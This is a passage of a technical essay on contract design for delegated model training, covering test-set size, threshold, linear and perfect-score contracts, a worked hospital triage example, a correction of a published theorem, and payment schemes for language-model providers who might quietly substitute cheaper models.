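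*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) extends this formula to services that the client can cancel at any time. The required budget is again the cost saved by cheating divided by how well the scores reveal the cheating, but calculated for the cancellation rule that makes this ratio largest.

Real agents have more than two options, some of which are hard to tell apart. Saig and colleagues ran experiments on recognising handwritten digits in which the agent could choose among training sets of 16 to 32,768 examples, each about 1.4 times the size of the one before. The budget needed to reach 85% accuracy fell as the validation set grew, but it stayed above the cost of the data at all reasonable validation set sizes. This is probably because the next smaller training set produces a model with nearly the same accuracy, so the two are hard to distinguish even with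 a large validation set.

When effort is continuous, the agent can always cut it by an amount too small for the test to detect. *How Humans Help LLMs* measures the resulting loss to a buyer who pays annotators for careful work and checks m of their labels. Frick and colleagues had earlier shown that, with separate effort levels, a contract with two payment levels approaches the ideal benchmark exponentially fast in m. With continuous effort, the shortfall from the benchmark shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(m·log m), so reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/(ε²·log(1/ε)) checks.

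That model has a different kind of effort and a different utility function, so its rate does not carry over directly to the hospital. But it helps explain the form of the theorem. The exponential bound applies to shortfalls larger than ε, and the definition tolerates smaller ones. To tolerate less, the principal needs a more precise measurement, which requires a test set that grows as 1/ε².

The theorem takes the logarithm of d/ε. This logarithm has little to do with the one that appeared in learning, which was of the number of candidate models. For the hospital at ε = 0.05, d/ε is 2,000 and its natural logarithm is 7.6. For a class with D = 10,000 and four million records, the number of possible labellings can have more than 30,000 digits, and its natural logarithm is then about 70,000.

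The agent also has many options, since he can choose any n, but this doesn't require a larger test set because he chooses before anyone scores a model. He compares expected payments, each of which depends only on the probability that one model passes. If he could score many models on the hospital's patients and deliver the one that did best, the size of the test set would also have to include the logarithm from the learner's sample size.

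Zou's learning algorithm shows the same difference within a single procedure. It uses one sample to build an average prediction for each case, with an excess error of order √((D + log(1/δ))/n). It then uses another sample to choose the cut-off that turns this prediction into a decision. This choice adds at most 14·√(log(4e/δ)/n) to the error, which does not depend on D. Choosing the cut-off therefore takes about as many examples as grading, even though there are infinitely many possible cut-offs.

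### The medium test-set regime

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask whether a test set can be large enough to make hidden action insignificant but still too small to make delegation pointless. They call this range of sizes the medium test-set regime. Its lower end is the size in the theorem, which grows with the logarithm of d. Its upper end is the number of examples needed to learn an ε-optimal model, which grows in proportion to D.

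The table compares the two with all constants set to 1. It uses natural logarithms and takes d = √D, as in the running example.

| VC dimension D | Test set, ε = 0.05 | Learning, ε = 0.05 | Test set, ε = 0.01 | Learning, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,119 | 40,000 | 69,078 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 3,040 | 4 million | 92,103 | 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 3,961 | 400 million | 115,129 | 10 billion |

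When D rises from 100 to 1,000,000, the required test set at ε = 0.05 less than doubles, while the data needed for learning grows ten-thousandfold. Confusing the two meanings of d matters little here because d is inside a logarithm. Using D instead of √D there changes the three test sets at ε = 0.05 to 3,040, 4,882 and 6,724.

These numbers show orders of growth and are not recommendations. For D = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the table gives 92,103 test patients, while the proof's formula gives about 17,060 for a shortfall of exactly 0.01. The regime can also disappear when the models are very simple. For straight lines in a plane, with D = 3 and ε = 0.05, the same calculation gives 1,418 examples for the test set, more than the 1,200 needed for learning.

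For the hospital, the regime at ε = 0.05 runs from about 3,000 to four million patients. If the hospital trained on only 3,000 labelled patients, the error curve would put its excess error at 100/√3,000, or about 1.8. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing with so little data.

The comparison with D/ε² becomes less informative as ε shrinks, because ε measures different things for the test set and for learning. For the test set, it is the utility the principal is willing to lose, and for learning, it is the model's excess error. By the same formula, a hospital that wants to lose no more than 0.001 to hidden effort would need about 11.5 million test patients. That still counts as medium, because learning a model with an excess error of 0.001 would take ten billion examples. But the hospital wanted a model trained on only four million records, and its test set would now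 be almost three times that size. With constants set to 1, the test set is larger than the training set once ε falls below about 0.0017.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that a principal in this regime can delegate without considering hidden action. If the test set is large enough, they treat the observed accuracy as exactly 1 − θ − d/n^p and concentrate on the principal's ignorance of θ. Their simplest contract, which pays in proportion to the score, works with a single test example but guarantees only 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the first-best utility. A principal who does not know θ can rely on that guarantee only if θ lies within a certain range. With hidden action set aside, the researchers can compute an optimal contract for any finite list of possible values of θ, as long as the principal can say how likely each one is.

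## Does the argument hold, and must the test set grow with model complexity?

The theorem fails for the first-best contract, which is the contract it is stated for. That contract makes no allowance for an unlucky test, so a provider who does the work loses money however large the test set is. The theorem holds if the hospital lowers the passing threshold a little and pays a little more, and the test set then does not need to grow with the complexity of the model. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues publish neither result, but both follow from their model.

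### An honest provider loses money

The first-best contract pays $250,000 for a score of at least 90%. The payment exactly equals the cost of four million records, and the threshold exactly equals the accuracy of a model trained on them. On a finite test, such a model scores below 90% about half the time. A provider who trains on all four million records therefore spends $250,000 for a roughly even chance of getting it back, and loses about $125,000 on average, or αn*/2 in general.

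He loses money if he collects n* or more records, because that much data now costs more than $250,000, the most he can be paid. Collecting fewer can be profitable, but only if the test is so noisy that a clearly worse model has a good chance of passing. The table gives his most profitable choice for several sizes of test set.

| Test patients | Correct answers needed | Records he collects | Chance of passing | Hospital's utility |
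|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 342,000 | 78% | 0.760 |
| 10 | 9 | 800,000 | 50% | 0.826 |
| 40 | 36 | 1.15 million | 30% | 0.849 |
| 50 or more | 90% of them | none | close to 0 | that of an untrained model |

With 40 test patients, he spends about $72,000 on records for a 30% chance of $250,000, which leaves him an average profit of about $4,000. With 50, buying any records loses him money on average, so the hospital no longer gets a model trained on them. He either declines the job or delivers a free rule, such as admitting every patient, and hopes for a very lucky test result.

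Adding thousands more test examples doesn't bring the model back. As the test set size m grows, the honest provider's chance of passing approaches one half. It jumps to one only when the score is exact, which no finite test achieves. The theorem therefore fails whether OPT means the first-best utility or the best utility any contract could achieve with the same test set.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the first-best contract may not be optimal when test accuracy is random, but they still apply it to random scores in their definition of insignificant hidden action.

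Economists have long known when a contract of this form works. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes three cases in which a principal can get the first-best outcome without seeing the agent's effort.

In one case there is no uncertainty, and the principal pays a fixed wage if the result reaches the first-best level and nothing otherwise. The theorem's contract has this form. In another case there is noise, but an agent who does the full job is certain to reach the required level, so any result below it proves that he did less. A hospital's test meets neither condition, because an honest provider can fail it and a lazy one can pass.

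The remaining case is a risk-neutral agent, to whom the principal can in effect rent out the business. The hospital would pay $250,000 for a score of 90% and add or subtract $100,000 for each percentage point above or below it. The provider would then weigh accuracy against the cost of data exactly as the hospital does. But at a score of 87% he would owe the hospital $50,000, which limited liability rules out.

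### What goes wrong in the proof

The published proof shows that overshooting the target is better for the agent than falling short by the same amount. It doesn't compare either plan with collecting nothing, which earns him zero. Overshooting always loses money under the first-best contract, so he would prefer collecting nothing to either plan.

The algebra also contains errors. For an agent who falls short by Δ, the error curve gives n₁ = n*·(e*/(e* + Δ))^(1/p). The printed formula is n*·d^p/(d + Δ)^p, which has d in place of e* and the exponent p in place of 1/p. For the hospital, the provider would have to leave out about 1.2 million of his four million records to lose a full percentage point of accuracy, but the printed formula implies that leaving out 200 would be enough.

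The printed expression for κ, the extra cost of overshooting as a share of the payment, is different again. At Δ = 0.01 it requires the square root of a negative number. Exchanging p and 1/p throughout and deleting a stray factor of 2 gives the correct expression. With p = 1/2 and u = Δ/e*, it simplifies to

κ = 4u/(1 − u²)².

The proof works only if κ is below 1, because otherwise the extra records cost more than the whole payment. κ reaches 1 when u is about 0.225, which for the hospital is a shortfall of 1.13 percentage points. Beyond that point the comparison fails, however large the test set is. At u = 1, overshooting would require infinitely many records, and above u = 1 it would require an error below θ, the lowest achievable. If the hospital tolerates a loss of ε = 0.05, every shortfall that the proof has to exclude is in this impossible range.

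These corrections also remove the reason for the logarithm of d. With the correct κ, 1/(1 − κ) grows without limit as u approaches 0.225, so it is not polynomial in d and 1/ε, and a valid proof needs a different comparison.

### A lower bar and a slightly higher payment

Suppose the principal lowers the bar by a margin γ, so that the agent passes if his test error is at most ℓ* + γ. Let q = exp(−2mγ²), which is Hoeffding's bound on the probability that the test is wrong by more than γ in one given direction. She pays

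T = αn*/(1 − 2q)

for a pass and nothing otherwise, and chooses m large enough that q is below one half.

1. An agent who collects n* examples has a true error of ℓ*. He fails only if the test overstates his error by more than γ, so he passes with probability at least 1 − q. His expected profit is at least T(1 − q) − αn*. Since αn* = T(1 − 2q), this equals Tq, which is positive, and he accepts the job.
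2. An agent whose true error is above ℓ* + 2γ passes only if the test understates his error by more than γ. The probability of this is less than q, so his expected profit is below Tq even if his data cost him nothing.
3. Collecting n* examples is therefore better for him than any choice that leaves the error above ℓ* + 2γ. Whatever he finally chooses, the error is at most ℓ* + 2γ.

The second step covers an agent who collects no data, a case the published proof left out. If he has a free model with an error below ℓ* + 2γ, he may deliver it, and the principal still gets the guaranteed accuracy.

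Her utility is at least 1 − ℓ* − 2γ − βT, compared with a first-best utility of 1 − ℓ* − αβn*. Her loss is therefore at most

2γ + αβn*·2q/(1 − 2q).

The first term is the accuracy she may give up by lowering the bar, and the second is the increase in the payment. The data bill αβn* is below 1, because otherwise even the first-best contract would give her negative utility and she would not order a model.

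Now set γ = ε/4, which makes the first term ε/2, and choose

m = (8/ε²)·ln(8/ε).

Then q = ε/8, and the second term is at most ε/2 as well. A test set of this size limits her loss from hidden effort to ε.

For ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 16,200 test patients. The hospital would pay $253,165 for a score of at least 88.75%, instead of $250,000 for 90%.

Neither d nor D appears in the formula. The same 16,200 patients are enough whether the class has a VC dimension of 100 or a million. Complexity could have entered in two places. One is the agent's decision, where it has no effect. A more complex model takes more data, so the agent could save more by cheating, but his payment grows in the same proportion as the data bill, so n* cancels out when he compares his options.

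Model complexity could also matter through the principal's loss when a bad model passes. A more complex model makes the payment larger, but she only orders data that is worth its price. If d doubles at the hospital's prices, she orders 6.3 million records instead of four million, and the data bill rises from 0.025 to 0.040. Because αβn* = p·e*, a bill above p/(1 + p), or one third at p = 1/2, would make her first-best utility negative. The amount at stake is limited by the value of accuracy, and accuracy cannot exceed 1.

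In the introduction to their first preprint, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a test set size of about 1/ε² examples, "independently of the model size", but their later theorem in the preprint includes log(d/ε). The calculation above supports the introduction's claim that the test set size does not depend on d, but adds a factor of ln(1/ε).

The medium test-set regime therefore still exists, and its lower end stays fixed as models become more complex. If the constant for learning is set to 1, learning takes more examples than this test set contains whenever D is larger than 8·ln(8/ε), which is about 41 at ε = 0.05.

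### How cautious the bound is

The formula covers every data bill up to 1, but the hospital's bill is only 0.025. Using that figure in the bound and choosing the best margin, γ = 0.021, reduces the required test set from 16,200 patients to about 2,400. The bar is then 87.9% and the payment is $330,000.

Both contracts guarantee that the hospital's loss relative to the first-best stays below 0.05, but the actual losses are smaller. Under the normal approximation for the test score, the provider maximizes his profit by collecting about 2.7 million records when the contract uses 2,400 test patients. His model is then right 88.9% of the time and passes with 95% probability. The hospital's utility is 0.858, which is 0.017 below the first-best. With 16,200 test patients, he collects about three million records and the loss is 0.007.

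A hospital that knows the error curve exactly can do much better. Suppose it tests the model on only 738 patients and pays $335,000 if the model gets at least 659 right (89.3%). The provider then profits most by collecting about 3.9 million records. If he collects much less, his chance of passing falls faster than his costs. With 3.9 million records he passes about three times in four, so his expected payment is only slightly above his costs, and the hospital comes within 0.001 of its first-best utility.

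But this contract depends on the exact position of the error curve. If θ is 0.055 instead of 0.05, so that every model is half a percentage point worse than the hospital expects, the provider loses at least $49,000 on any substantial order and declines the job. Under the more lenient contract, with a bar of 87.9%, he still expects a profit of about $110,000 after the same shift and delivers a model that is right almost 89% of the time. The lenient contract always gives the hospital somewhat less utility, but it can still work when the hospital misjudges the curve.

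### Setting the bar too high

Saig and colleagues observed this asymmetry in an experiment with real learning curves. Their buyer does not know the curve, so she trains models on parts of a small pilot dataset, fits a power law to their accuracies and extrapolates to larger training sets. She then uses the estimated curve to design a contract for a fixed budget. The agent knows the true curve and chooses the training-set size that earns him the most.

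They repeated this with pilot sets of different sizes, divided in several ways, and compared the error in the extrapolation with the accuracy the buyer lost. Her loss grew gradually with the size of her mistake when she underestimated accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when she overestimated it even slightly, because the agent's best response was then to train on the smallest dataset available.

In the hospital example, the two mistakes have very different effects. If the bar is one percentage point too low, the provider can use less data, and the hospital gets a model that is about one point worse. If the bar is one point too high, at 91%, reaching it takes 6.25 million records, which cost about $391,000. The payment is only $250,000, so the provider won't try to reach the bar and will make only the minimum effort.

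The first-best contract has the same defect even when the estimate has no error. It sets the threshold at the true expected accuracy, which is still too high because the test is noisy and the payment only covers the cost of the data.

The proof of the lenient contract extends to a buyer who knows θ only to within η. She adds η to her estimated target error, then lowers the bar by γ as before. An honest agent still passes with probability at least 1 − q. The error he leaves is at most ℓ* + 2γ + 2η, so her uncertainty adds at most 2η. For example, if the hospital knows θ to within half a percentage point, its loss rises by at most 0.01.

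In the experiments of Saig and colleagues, a buyer who had to estimate the curve did much better by training single models on larger parts of her pilot data than by training several models on smaller parts. Repeated runs average out noise, but the smaller parts leave more of the curve to extrapolate, and an error there can put the bar on the wrong side.

### Lenient bars in monitoring theory

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, reach a similar recommendation from different assumptions. Their agent dislikes risk and chooses from a finite list of actions, and the principal receives many independent signals about his choice. They study how fast the cost of getting him to take a target action approaches its first-best level as the number of signals grows.

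With the best possible contract, the excess cost falls exponentially. The rate depends on how easily the signals distinguish the target action from the cheaper action that resembles it most. A contract with only two payment levels achieves the same rate if the principal sets the bar as low as she can without encouraging the agent to shirk.

Setting the bar means trading off false negatives, which fail an agent who did the work, against false positives, which pass one who did not. Frick and colleagues show that false negatives become the main source of waste once the data is rich. The principal has to compensate a risk-averse agent for the chance of failing after honest work. False positives matter only if they make shirking attractive, which a precise test prevents.

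Suppose the hospital's provider can collect only one million or four million records, which give a model 85% or 90% accuracy. If the pass mark is 87.5%, an honest provider's chance of failing halves with roughly every 214 patients added to the test. If the pass mark is just above 85%, it halves with about every 57. The 85% model still fails at this lower pass mark if the test is large enough.

Frick and colleagues cite a 1998 survey by Joseph and Kalwani as a sign that firms behave this way. Among surveyed firms that paid bonuses, the most common practice was to give them to 75–100% of workers.

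The hospital can't be too lenient if the provider can choose any number of records. If the bar is just above 85%, he delivers a model just good enough to clear it safely. So the less loss the hospital will accept, the smaller the margin γ has to be, and measuring accuracy to within γ takes a number of patients proportional to 1/γ².

*How Humans Help LLMs* shows that with continuous effort, the shortfall of a threshold contract shrinks only as 1/√(m·log m), while that of a linear contract with a suitable base payment shrinks as 1/m. No contract's shortfall shrinks faster than 1/m. This reverses the ranking that Frick and colleagues found for a finite list of actions, where linear contracts do much worse than threshold contracts.

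The proof also shows how an agent responds to a bar. The reward for a little more effort follows a bell-shaped curve, large near the bar and small far from it on either side. He increases his effort until this reward falls to the cost of the extra effort. This happens above the bar, at a distance of order √(log m/m), so he moves closer to the bar as the test becomes more precise. The provider in the hospital example likewise aims for 88.9% when the bar is 87.9%.

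The losses in both papers come from compensating the agent for risk. The hospital's provider cares only about his expected profit, so these rates don't limit what the hospital can achieve. This is why the finely tuned contract with 738 patients can come so close to the first-best. The hospital still has to know where to set the bar, and limited liability prevents it from fining a provider who misses it.

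With unlimited fines, the bar could be more lenient still. Mirrlees showed that a principal can approach the first-best outcome even with a very imprecise measure, by paying a nearly constant wage and threatening an enormous punishment for results so bad that an agent who did the work would almost never produce them. The argument requires that some possible results be overwhelmingly stronger evidence of shirking than others, and that the agent be able to bear the punishment, which rules out a provider whose worst outcome is not being paid.

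### Luck in training

Every calculation so far assumes that a model trained on n records has exactly the accuracy given by the error curve, but the curve shows only an average. Two providers who each collect four million records will draw different records, so one model may be right 90.5% of the time and the other 89.5%.

The published proof does not account for this difference. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to the gap between the test error and the expected error of a model trained on n examples. But the test error is measured on the one model delivered, so a larger test set brings it closer to that model's true error, not to the average error of all the models the agent might have trained.

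Test noise was larger than the variation from training in the experiments of Saig and colleagues, but this depends on the size of the test set. Suppose luck in training moves the accuracy of the hospital's model by a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Test noise is equally large with 3,600 test patients and smaller with more. With 16,200, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.55 points around the curve, and adding more test patients cannot bring it below 0.5.

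The lenient contract can absorb this luck at a price. Suppose the trained model's accuracy is within λ of the curve except with probability ρ. The principal lowers the bar by γ + λ instead of γ and replaces q with q + ρ in the payment. The same proof then limits her loss to

2(γ + λ) + αβn*·2(q + ρ)/(1 − 2(q + ρ)),

provided that q + ρ is below one half. A larger test set reduces γ and q but not λ and ρ. If 99% of the hospital's possible models are within one percentage point of the curve, the test set needed for a guarantee of 0.05 rises from about 2,400 patients to about 8,400. For a guarantee of 0.02, no test set is large enough, because the terms for training luck alone add up to slightly more than that.

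These figures come from the guarantee, and the actual loss may again be smaller. A provider can also hold back some of his own records, measure his model before delivering it, and collect more data if the result is disappointing. In the model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, he chooses n once, before he trains anything, so he cannot correct bad luck this way.

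## What can a buyer do with a smaller test set?

Suppose the hospital can test the finished model on only one patient. It cannot tell a good model from a mediocre one, but it can still give the provider a reason to collect data by promising him a fixed sum if the model gets that patient right and nothing otherwise. He doesn't know which patient the hospital will pick, so each extra percentage point of accuracy raises his chance of being paid by one percentage point.

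### Paying in proportion to the score

This is the simplest case of a linear contract, which pays a constant c times the measured accuracy. An agent who trains on n examples expects a profit of

c(1 − θ − d/n^p) − αn.

Only the average score appears in this expression, so an agent who cares only about his average profit collects the same number of records whether the hospital tests the model on one patient or a million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that the score is right on average, but its distribution can otherwise be anything, and the principal need not know it.

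Setting the derivative to zero gives his choice, n = (cpd/α)^(1/(p+1)). It helps to write s for βc, the share of the value of accuracy that the principal passes on to him. Then

n = n*·s^(1/(p+1)),

the excess error is e*/s^(p/(p+1)), and the principal's utility is

(1 − s)(1 − θ − e*/s^(p/(p+1))).

If s were 1, he would collect the first-best number of records, but she would hand over the entire value of the model. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues propose the slope

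c = 1/(β(p+1)^((p+1)/p)).

At this slope the excess error is exactly (p+1)e*, so the model's accuracy is 1 − θ − (p+1)e*. That is also the formula for the first-best utility. The principal keeps a share 1 − s of it, so she gets

1 − 1/(p+1)^((p+1)/p)

of the first-best utility. This is 75% at p = 1 and 70% at p = 1/2. As p approaches zero it falls to 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

The slope with the guarantee does not maximize the hospital's utility. The table compares it with the slope that does, found by solving for s numerically.

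| | Guaranteed slope | Best slope | First-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for a correct answer | $2.96 million | $519,000 | – |
| Records collected | 1.78 million | 557,000 | 4 million |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 81.6% | 90% |
| Provider's data costs | $111,000 | $35,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected payment | $2.59 million | $423,000 | $250,000 |
| Hospital's utility | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.875 |

Under either slope the provider earns far more than he spends. A linear contract makes the hospital pay the same rate for every point of accuracy, starting from zero, although the early points cost much less to produce than those near 90%. On the error curve, the first 50,000 records cost about $3,000 and bring the model to 50% accuracy.

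More test patients do not help if the contract stays linear, because the provider's choice and average payment stay the same. The hospital can benefit from them only by changing the shape of the contract. At most, it can gain the increase from 0.774 to 0.875, which is worth about $1 million to it.

### How much the guarantee is worth

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that, for any θ, p and d, there are prices at which no linear contract gets more than the guaranteed share of the first-best utility. Data is very expensive at these prices. With θ = 0.05 and p = 1/2, even the first-best model would be right only about 60% of the time. At the hospital's prices, the best linear contract gets 88% of the first-best utility, and the slope used for the guarantee gets exactly 70%.

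The attraction of the guaranteed slope is that the principal can calculate it from β and p alone. She does not need θ, provided that the agent accepts the job. His profit at this slope is non-negative if

e* ≤ (1 − θ)/(p+1)².

The value of e* depends on prices and not on θ, the task's lowest achievable error, so it is 0.05 for the hospital at any θ. The condition then holds for every θ up to about 0.89. If data is so expensive that the condition fails, the principal has to raise the slope until the agent breaks even, and she needs to know θ to calculate the increase.

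That range is too wide if the provider has a free alternative to training. Suppose that admitting every patient is right half the time. The provider can deliver that rule, spend nothing and collect half of c on average. He will train a model only if that earns him more, which it does for θ up to about 0.39. A hospital with an achievable error of 0.05 is still well within this narrower range.

The hospital also loses very little if it uses the wrong θ to set the better slope. If it pays $519,000 for a correct answer and θ turns out to be 0.15 instead of 0.05, its utility is less than 0.001 below what the best slope for that θ would give. To set the better slope, it mainly needs a fair idea of the price of data and of how fast accuracy improves.

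A more serious limitation is that the guarantee is measured from zero accuracy. A hospital that can get 50% accuracy for free would gain 0.375 from the first-best contract. The guaranteed slope brings it 0.116, or 31% of that gain, and the best slope brings it 73%. A hospital that already has a triage rule that is right 85% of the time should keep the rule and not offer a contract with either slope.

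### Fines and prizes

If the hospital could fine the provider, it could get the first-best outcome by testing the model on a single patient, but limited liability rules out fines. Under Holmström's rental contract, which adds or subtracts $100,000 for each point above or below 90%, the provider would receive $1.25 million if the model gets the patient right and owe $8.75 million if it doesn't. He would collect four million records, his model would be right 90% of the time, and he would receive $250,000 on average, which exactly covers his costs.

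Without fines, the hospital can use large prizes. An appendix to *Delegated Classification*, by Saig and colleagues, covers the case where the buyer wants the highest effort level and higher scores are always stronger evidence of effort. In that case, the contract with the lowest expected payment pays only for a perfect score.

The same idea works for the hospital, where effort is continuous. A model with accuracy a gets all m patients right with probability a^m. The provider will stop at a given n only if one more record would add as much to his expected prize as it costs. The expected payment is then 1/m of the expected payment under a linear contract for the same n. The table shows the best prize for several test sizes.

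| Test patients | Prize for a perfect score | Chance of winning | Records collected | Hospital's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $519,000 | 82% | 557,000 | 0.774 |
| 10 | $951,000 | 26% | 1.72 million | 0.849 |
| 20 | $2.4 million | 9% | 2.42 million | 0.865 |
| 36 | $11.1 million | 2.3% | 4 million | 0.875 |

With 36 patients, the hospital gets its full first-best utility. The expected prize is $250,000 at four million records, and at any other number the provider would lose money. In general, a perfect-score contract reaches the first-best when

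m = (1 − θ − e*)/(p·e*),

apart from rounding. This is far below the thousands of patients in the theorem on hidden effort, and it grows only in proportion to 1/e*.

The contract would probably fail in practice. The provider would have to spend $250,000 for a 2.3% chance of $11.1 million, and his average profit is zero, so any dislike of risk would make him refuse. A small error in the assumed value of θ would also make him refuse. If θ is 0.055 instead of 0.05, he loses about $45,000 on average by collecting four million records, and he would lose money with any other number too. The hospital would also have to be able to pay a prize larger than the $10 million that perfect accuracy is worth to it. Saig and colleagues call such contracts impractical for delegated learning because a perfect score becomes exponentially less likely as the test grows.

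A payment based on one patient is much easier to accept. Under the best linear contract, the provider risks $35,000 for an 82% chance of $519,000. Suppose he has $1 million in capital and logarithmic utility, a standard way to model dislike of risk. He would accept and collect about 600,000 records, slightly more than the 557,000 a risk-neutral provider would choose, because a better model makes the payment more certain. If he had only $50,000, he would collect about 400,000 because the possible loss would matter more to him.

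So noise changes a risk-averse agent's choice, and the 63% guarantee no longer applies to him. The size of the effect depends on how large the payment is relative to his wealth. A large provider with hundreds of similar contracts would earn close to the expected total, so risk neutrality is a better assumption for it than for a small firm with one client.

### The smallest top payment

A buyer with a fixed budget must consider the largest payment a contract could require, which Saig and colleagues minimize. With two effort levels, the minimum is the difference in cost divided by the total variation distance between the two distributions of scores.

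Let B be the largest payment, and suppose the contract pays some fraction of B for each possible score. Working hard raises the agent's expected payment by B times the increase in the expected fraction, and this must cover the extra cost of working hard. The increase is largest if the contract pays all of B for every score that hard work makes more likely, and nothing for the rest. This largest increase is, by definition, the total variation distance between the score distributions with and without hard work, so the smallest possible B is the extra cost divided by that distance.

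The contract is also a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the agent did little, and the principal pays when the score leads them to reject it. The principal can make two errors, paying an agent who did little or refusing to pay one who worked hard. The chance of payment is higher for an agent who worked hard than for one who did little, by 1 minus the sum of the two error probabilities, so the cheapest contract is the test with the smallest sum. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that this test compares the likelihoods of the score under the two hypotheses. Saig and colleagues prove that the correspondence between contracts and tests is exact in both directions.

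The table applies this to an agent who can deliver a model with either 80% or 85% accuracy.

| Test examples | Correct answers needed | 85% model fails | 80% model passes | Top payment ÷ difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 46% | 38% | 5.9 |
| 100 | 83 | 24% | 27% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 826 | about 2% | about 2% | 1.04 |

For the hospital's provider, these two models take about 444,000 and one million records, and the second costs about $35,000 more. The top payment must therefore be about $206,000 with ten test patients, $71,000 with a hundred and $36,000 with a thousand. The $36,000 payment would lead him to choose the better model but would not cover the $62,500 that its data costs. Saig and colleagues solve this by adding the cost of the cheapest option to every payment, whatever the score. This doesn't change which option he prefers, and it ensures that he doesn't lose money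 on average.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred test examples. Going from 10 to 100 cuts the top payment by about two thirds, and going from 100 to 1,000 cuts the remainder by about half. After that the payment can fall by only another 4%.

The payment falls more slowly as the test set grows when the provider can choose any number of records. At four million records, one more percentage point of accuracy costs the hospital's provider $100,000 at the going rate, so it must raise his expected payment by the same amount. With ten test patients and a bar of nine correct answers, the extra point raises his chance of passing by only 3.9 percentage points, so the payment for passing must be about $2.6 million. With a hundred patients and a bar of 90, his chance rises by 13 percentage points, and a payment of about $758,000 is enough.

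In this range, quadrupling the test set roughly halves the top payment. Beyond a few hundred patients, the hospital must also make sure the payment covers his costs, as the contract with 738 patients and a payment of $335,000 does.

The hospital thus has to choose between a low top payment and a low average payment. With 36 patients, it could pay about $1.24 million for at least 33 correct answers, instead of $11.1 million for a perfect score. The provider would still collect four million records but would pass about half the time. His average payment would rise from $250,000 to about $630,000, and the hospital's utility would fall from 0.875 to 0.837.

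### When a single bar is enough

With two effort levels, the cheapest contract uses a single score threshold if a higher score is always stronger evidence of more effort. This condition, which economists call the monotone likelihood ratio property, holds when the model's accuracy rises with the amount of data and the test examples are independent.

With three or more levels, this property does not guarantee that a single bar is best. Saig and colleagues give an example with ten test examples and three options, which have accuracies of 50%, 65% and 80% and cost 0, 0.45 and 1. To get the 80% model with the lowest possible top payment, the hospital pays 1.10 for seven correct answers and 1.46 for eight or more. With a single bar, it has to pay 1.51, because the agent has two cheaper options. A bar of eight best separates the 80% model from the 65% one, but the hospital also has to deter him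 from delivering the 50% model, which costs him nothing.

They prove that a single bar is enough if the probability of reaching it is a concave function of cost, meaning that it rises with spending at a diminishing rate. The bar is the lowest score that is more likely under the target effort than under the next level down. Under this condition, an agent who does not gain by dropping one level does not gain by dropping further, so the two-level formula gives the whole contract. Error curves that follow a power law down to zero error satisfy the condition once the smallest available training set is large enough.

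Real learning curves often break the condition without much harm. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the researchers computed the cheapest contracts for a test of ten examples. A single bar was optimal in 94% of cases when the agent trained a multilayer perceptron, and in 82% with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Restricting the buyer to a single bar raised the top payment by an average of 0.04% for the perceptron and 0.71% for the boosted trees. A hospital therefore has little reason to negotiate a more complicated payment schedule.

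In the same experiments, the perceptron needed more training data than the boosted trees to reach 85% accuracy, and it required a higher top payment at every test size. A larger test set lowered the payment for both methods and narrowed the difference between them.

The payment depends on both the price of the data and how clearly the scores separate the desired training set from smaller ones. Both methods needed about 23,000 training examples to reach 94% accuracy, but the top payment was higher for the boosted trees by roughly the price of 100,000 examples. At 74% accuracy, both needed about 362 examples, and the top payment was lower for the boosted trees by roughly the price of 100. The payments can differ this way because two learning curves can have very different slopes where they cross. A buyer who chooses a method only by how much data it needs may therefore choose the one that is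 more expensive to delegate.

### Contracts for language models

Since 2024, researchers have applied these contracts to companies that sell access to language models. Here the hidden action is the choice of model or the amount of computation, and a test may consist of a single answer. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) consider a client who pays for each token, the unit of text that a model produces. The provider can answer with a smaller, cheaper model and keep the savings. The researchers propose scoring each answer automatically and paying according to the score instead.

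The link with hypothesis testing extends to any number of models, and to clients who know only an upper limit b on the difference in cost between the best model and the cheapest. The lowest possible maximum payment is then b/(1 − R), where R is the worst-case sum of the two error probabilities. The lowest possible expected payment is b/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the worst-case ratio of the chance of payment for a cheaper model to the chance for the best model.

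Researchers calculated payments for three sizes of the CodeLlama model on two sets of programming problems, where an answer either passes all its tests or fails. The easier set required higher payments because the largest model's lead over the others was smaller there, so a pass was weaker evidence that the provider had used it. Not knowing the provider's costs raised the payments by about 15% on both sets.

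One comparison of contracts for Llama 2 models used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, with another model grading the answers from 1 to 10. The payments, in dollars per million tokens, are rough estimates based on electricity use.

| Contract minimizes | Expected payment | Top payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payment | 4.19 | 10.6 | 5.2 |
| Top payment | 4.73 | 6.16 | 1.71 |

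The client pays 13% more on average but cuts the top payment by 42% and the standard deviation of payments by two thirds. Saig and colleagues note that the contract with the lowest expected payment may deter risk-averse providers, because it pays only for answers with the highest grade. The hospital faces the same choice on a much larger scale when it decides whether to pay only for a perfect score or to set a lower threshold.

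Sreenivas and Larson (2026) also tested linear contracts with language models in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. An agent secretly chose between two models, decided how many tokens to spend, and received a share of the value of its accuracy. Both the buyer and the agent were learning algorithms, and the agent was scored on only 16 questions per round. After 2,000 rounds with varying shares, the share at which the agent switched to the better model was typically within 10–15% of the theory's prediction. The agent learned roughly the right response despite the noise in such small tests, though it had many rounds to do so.

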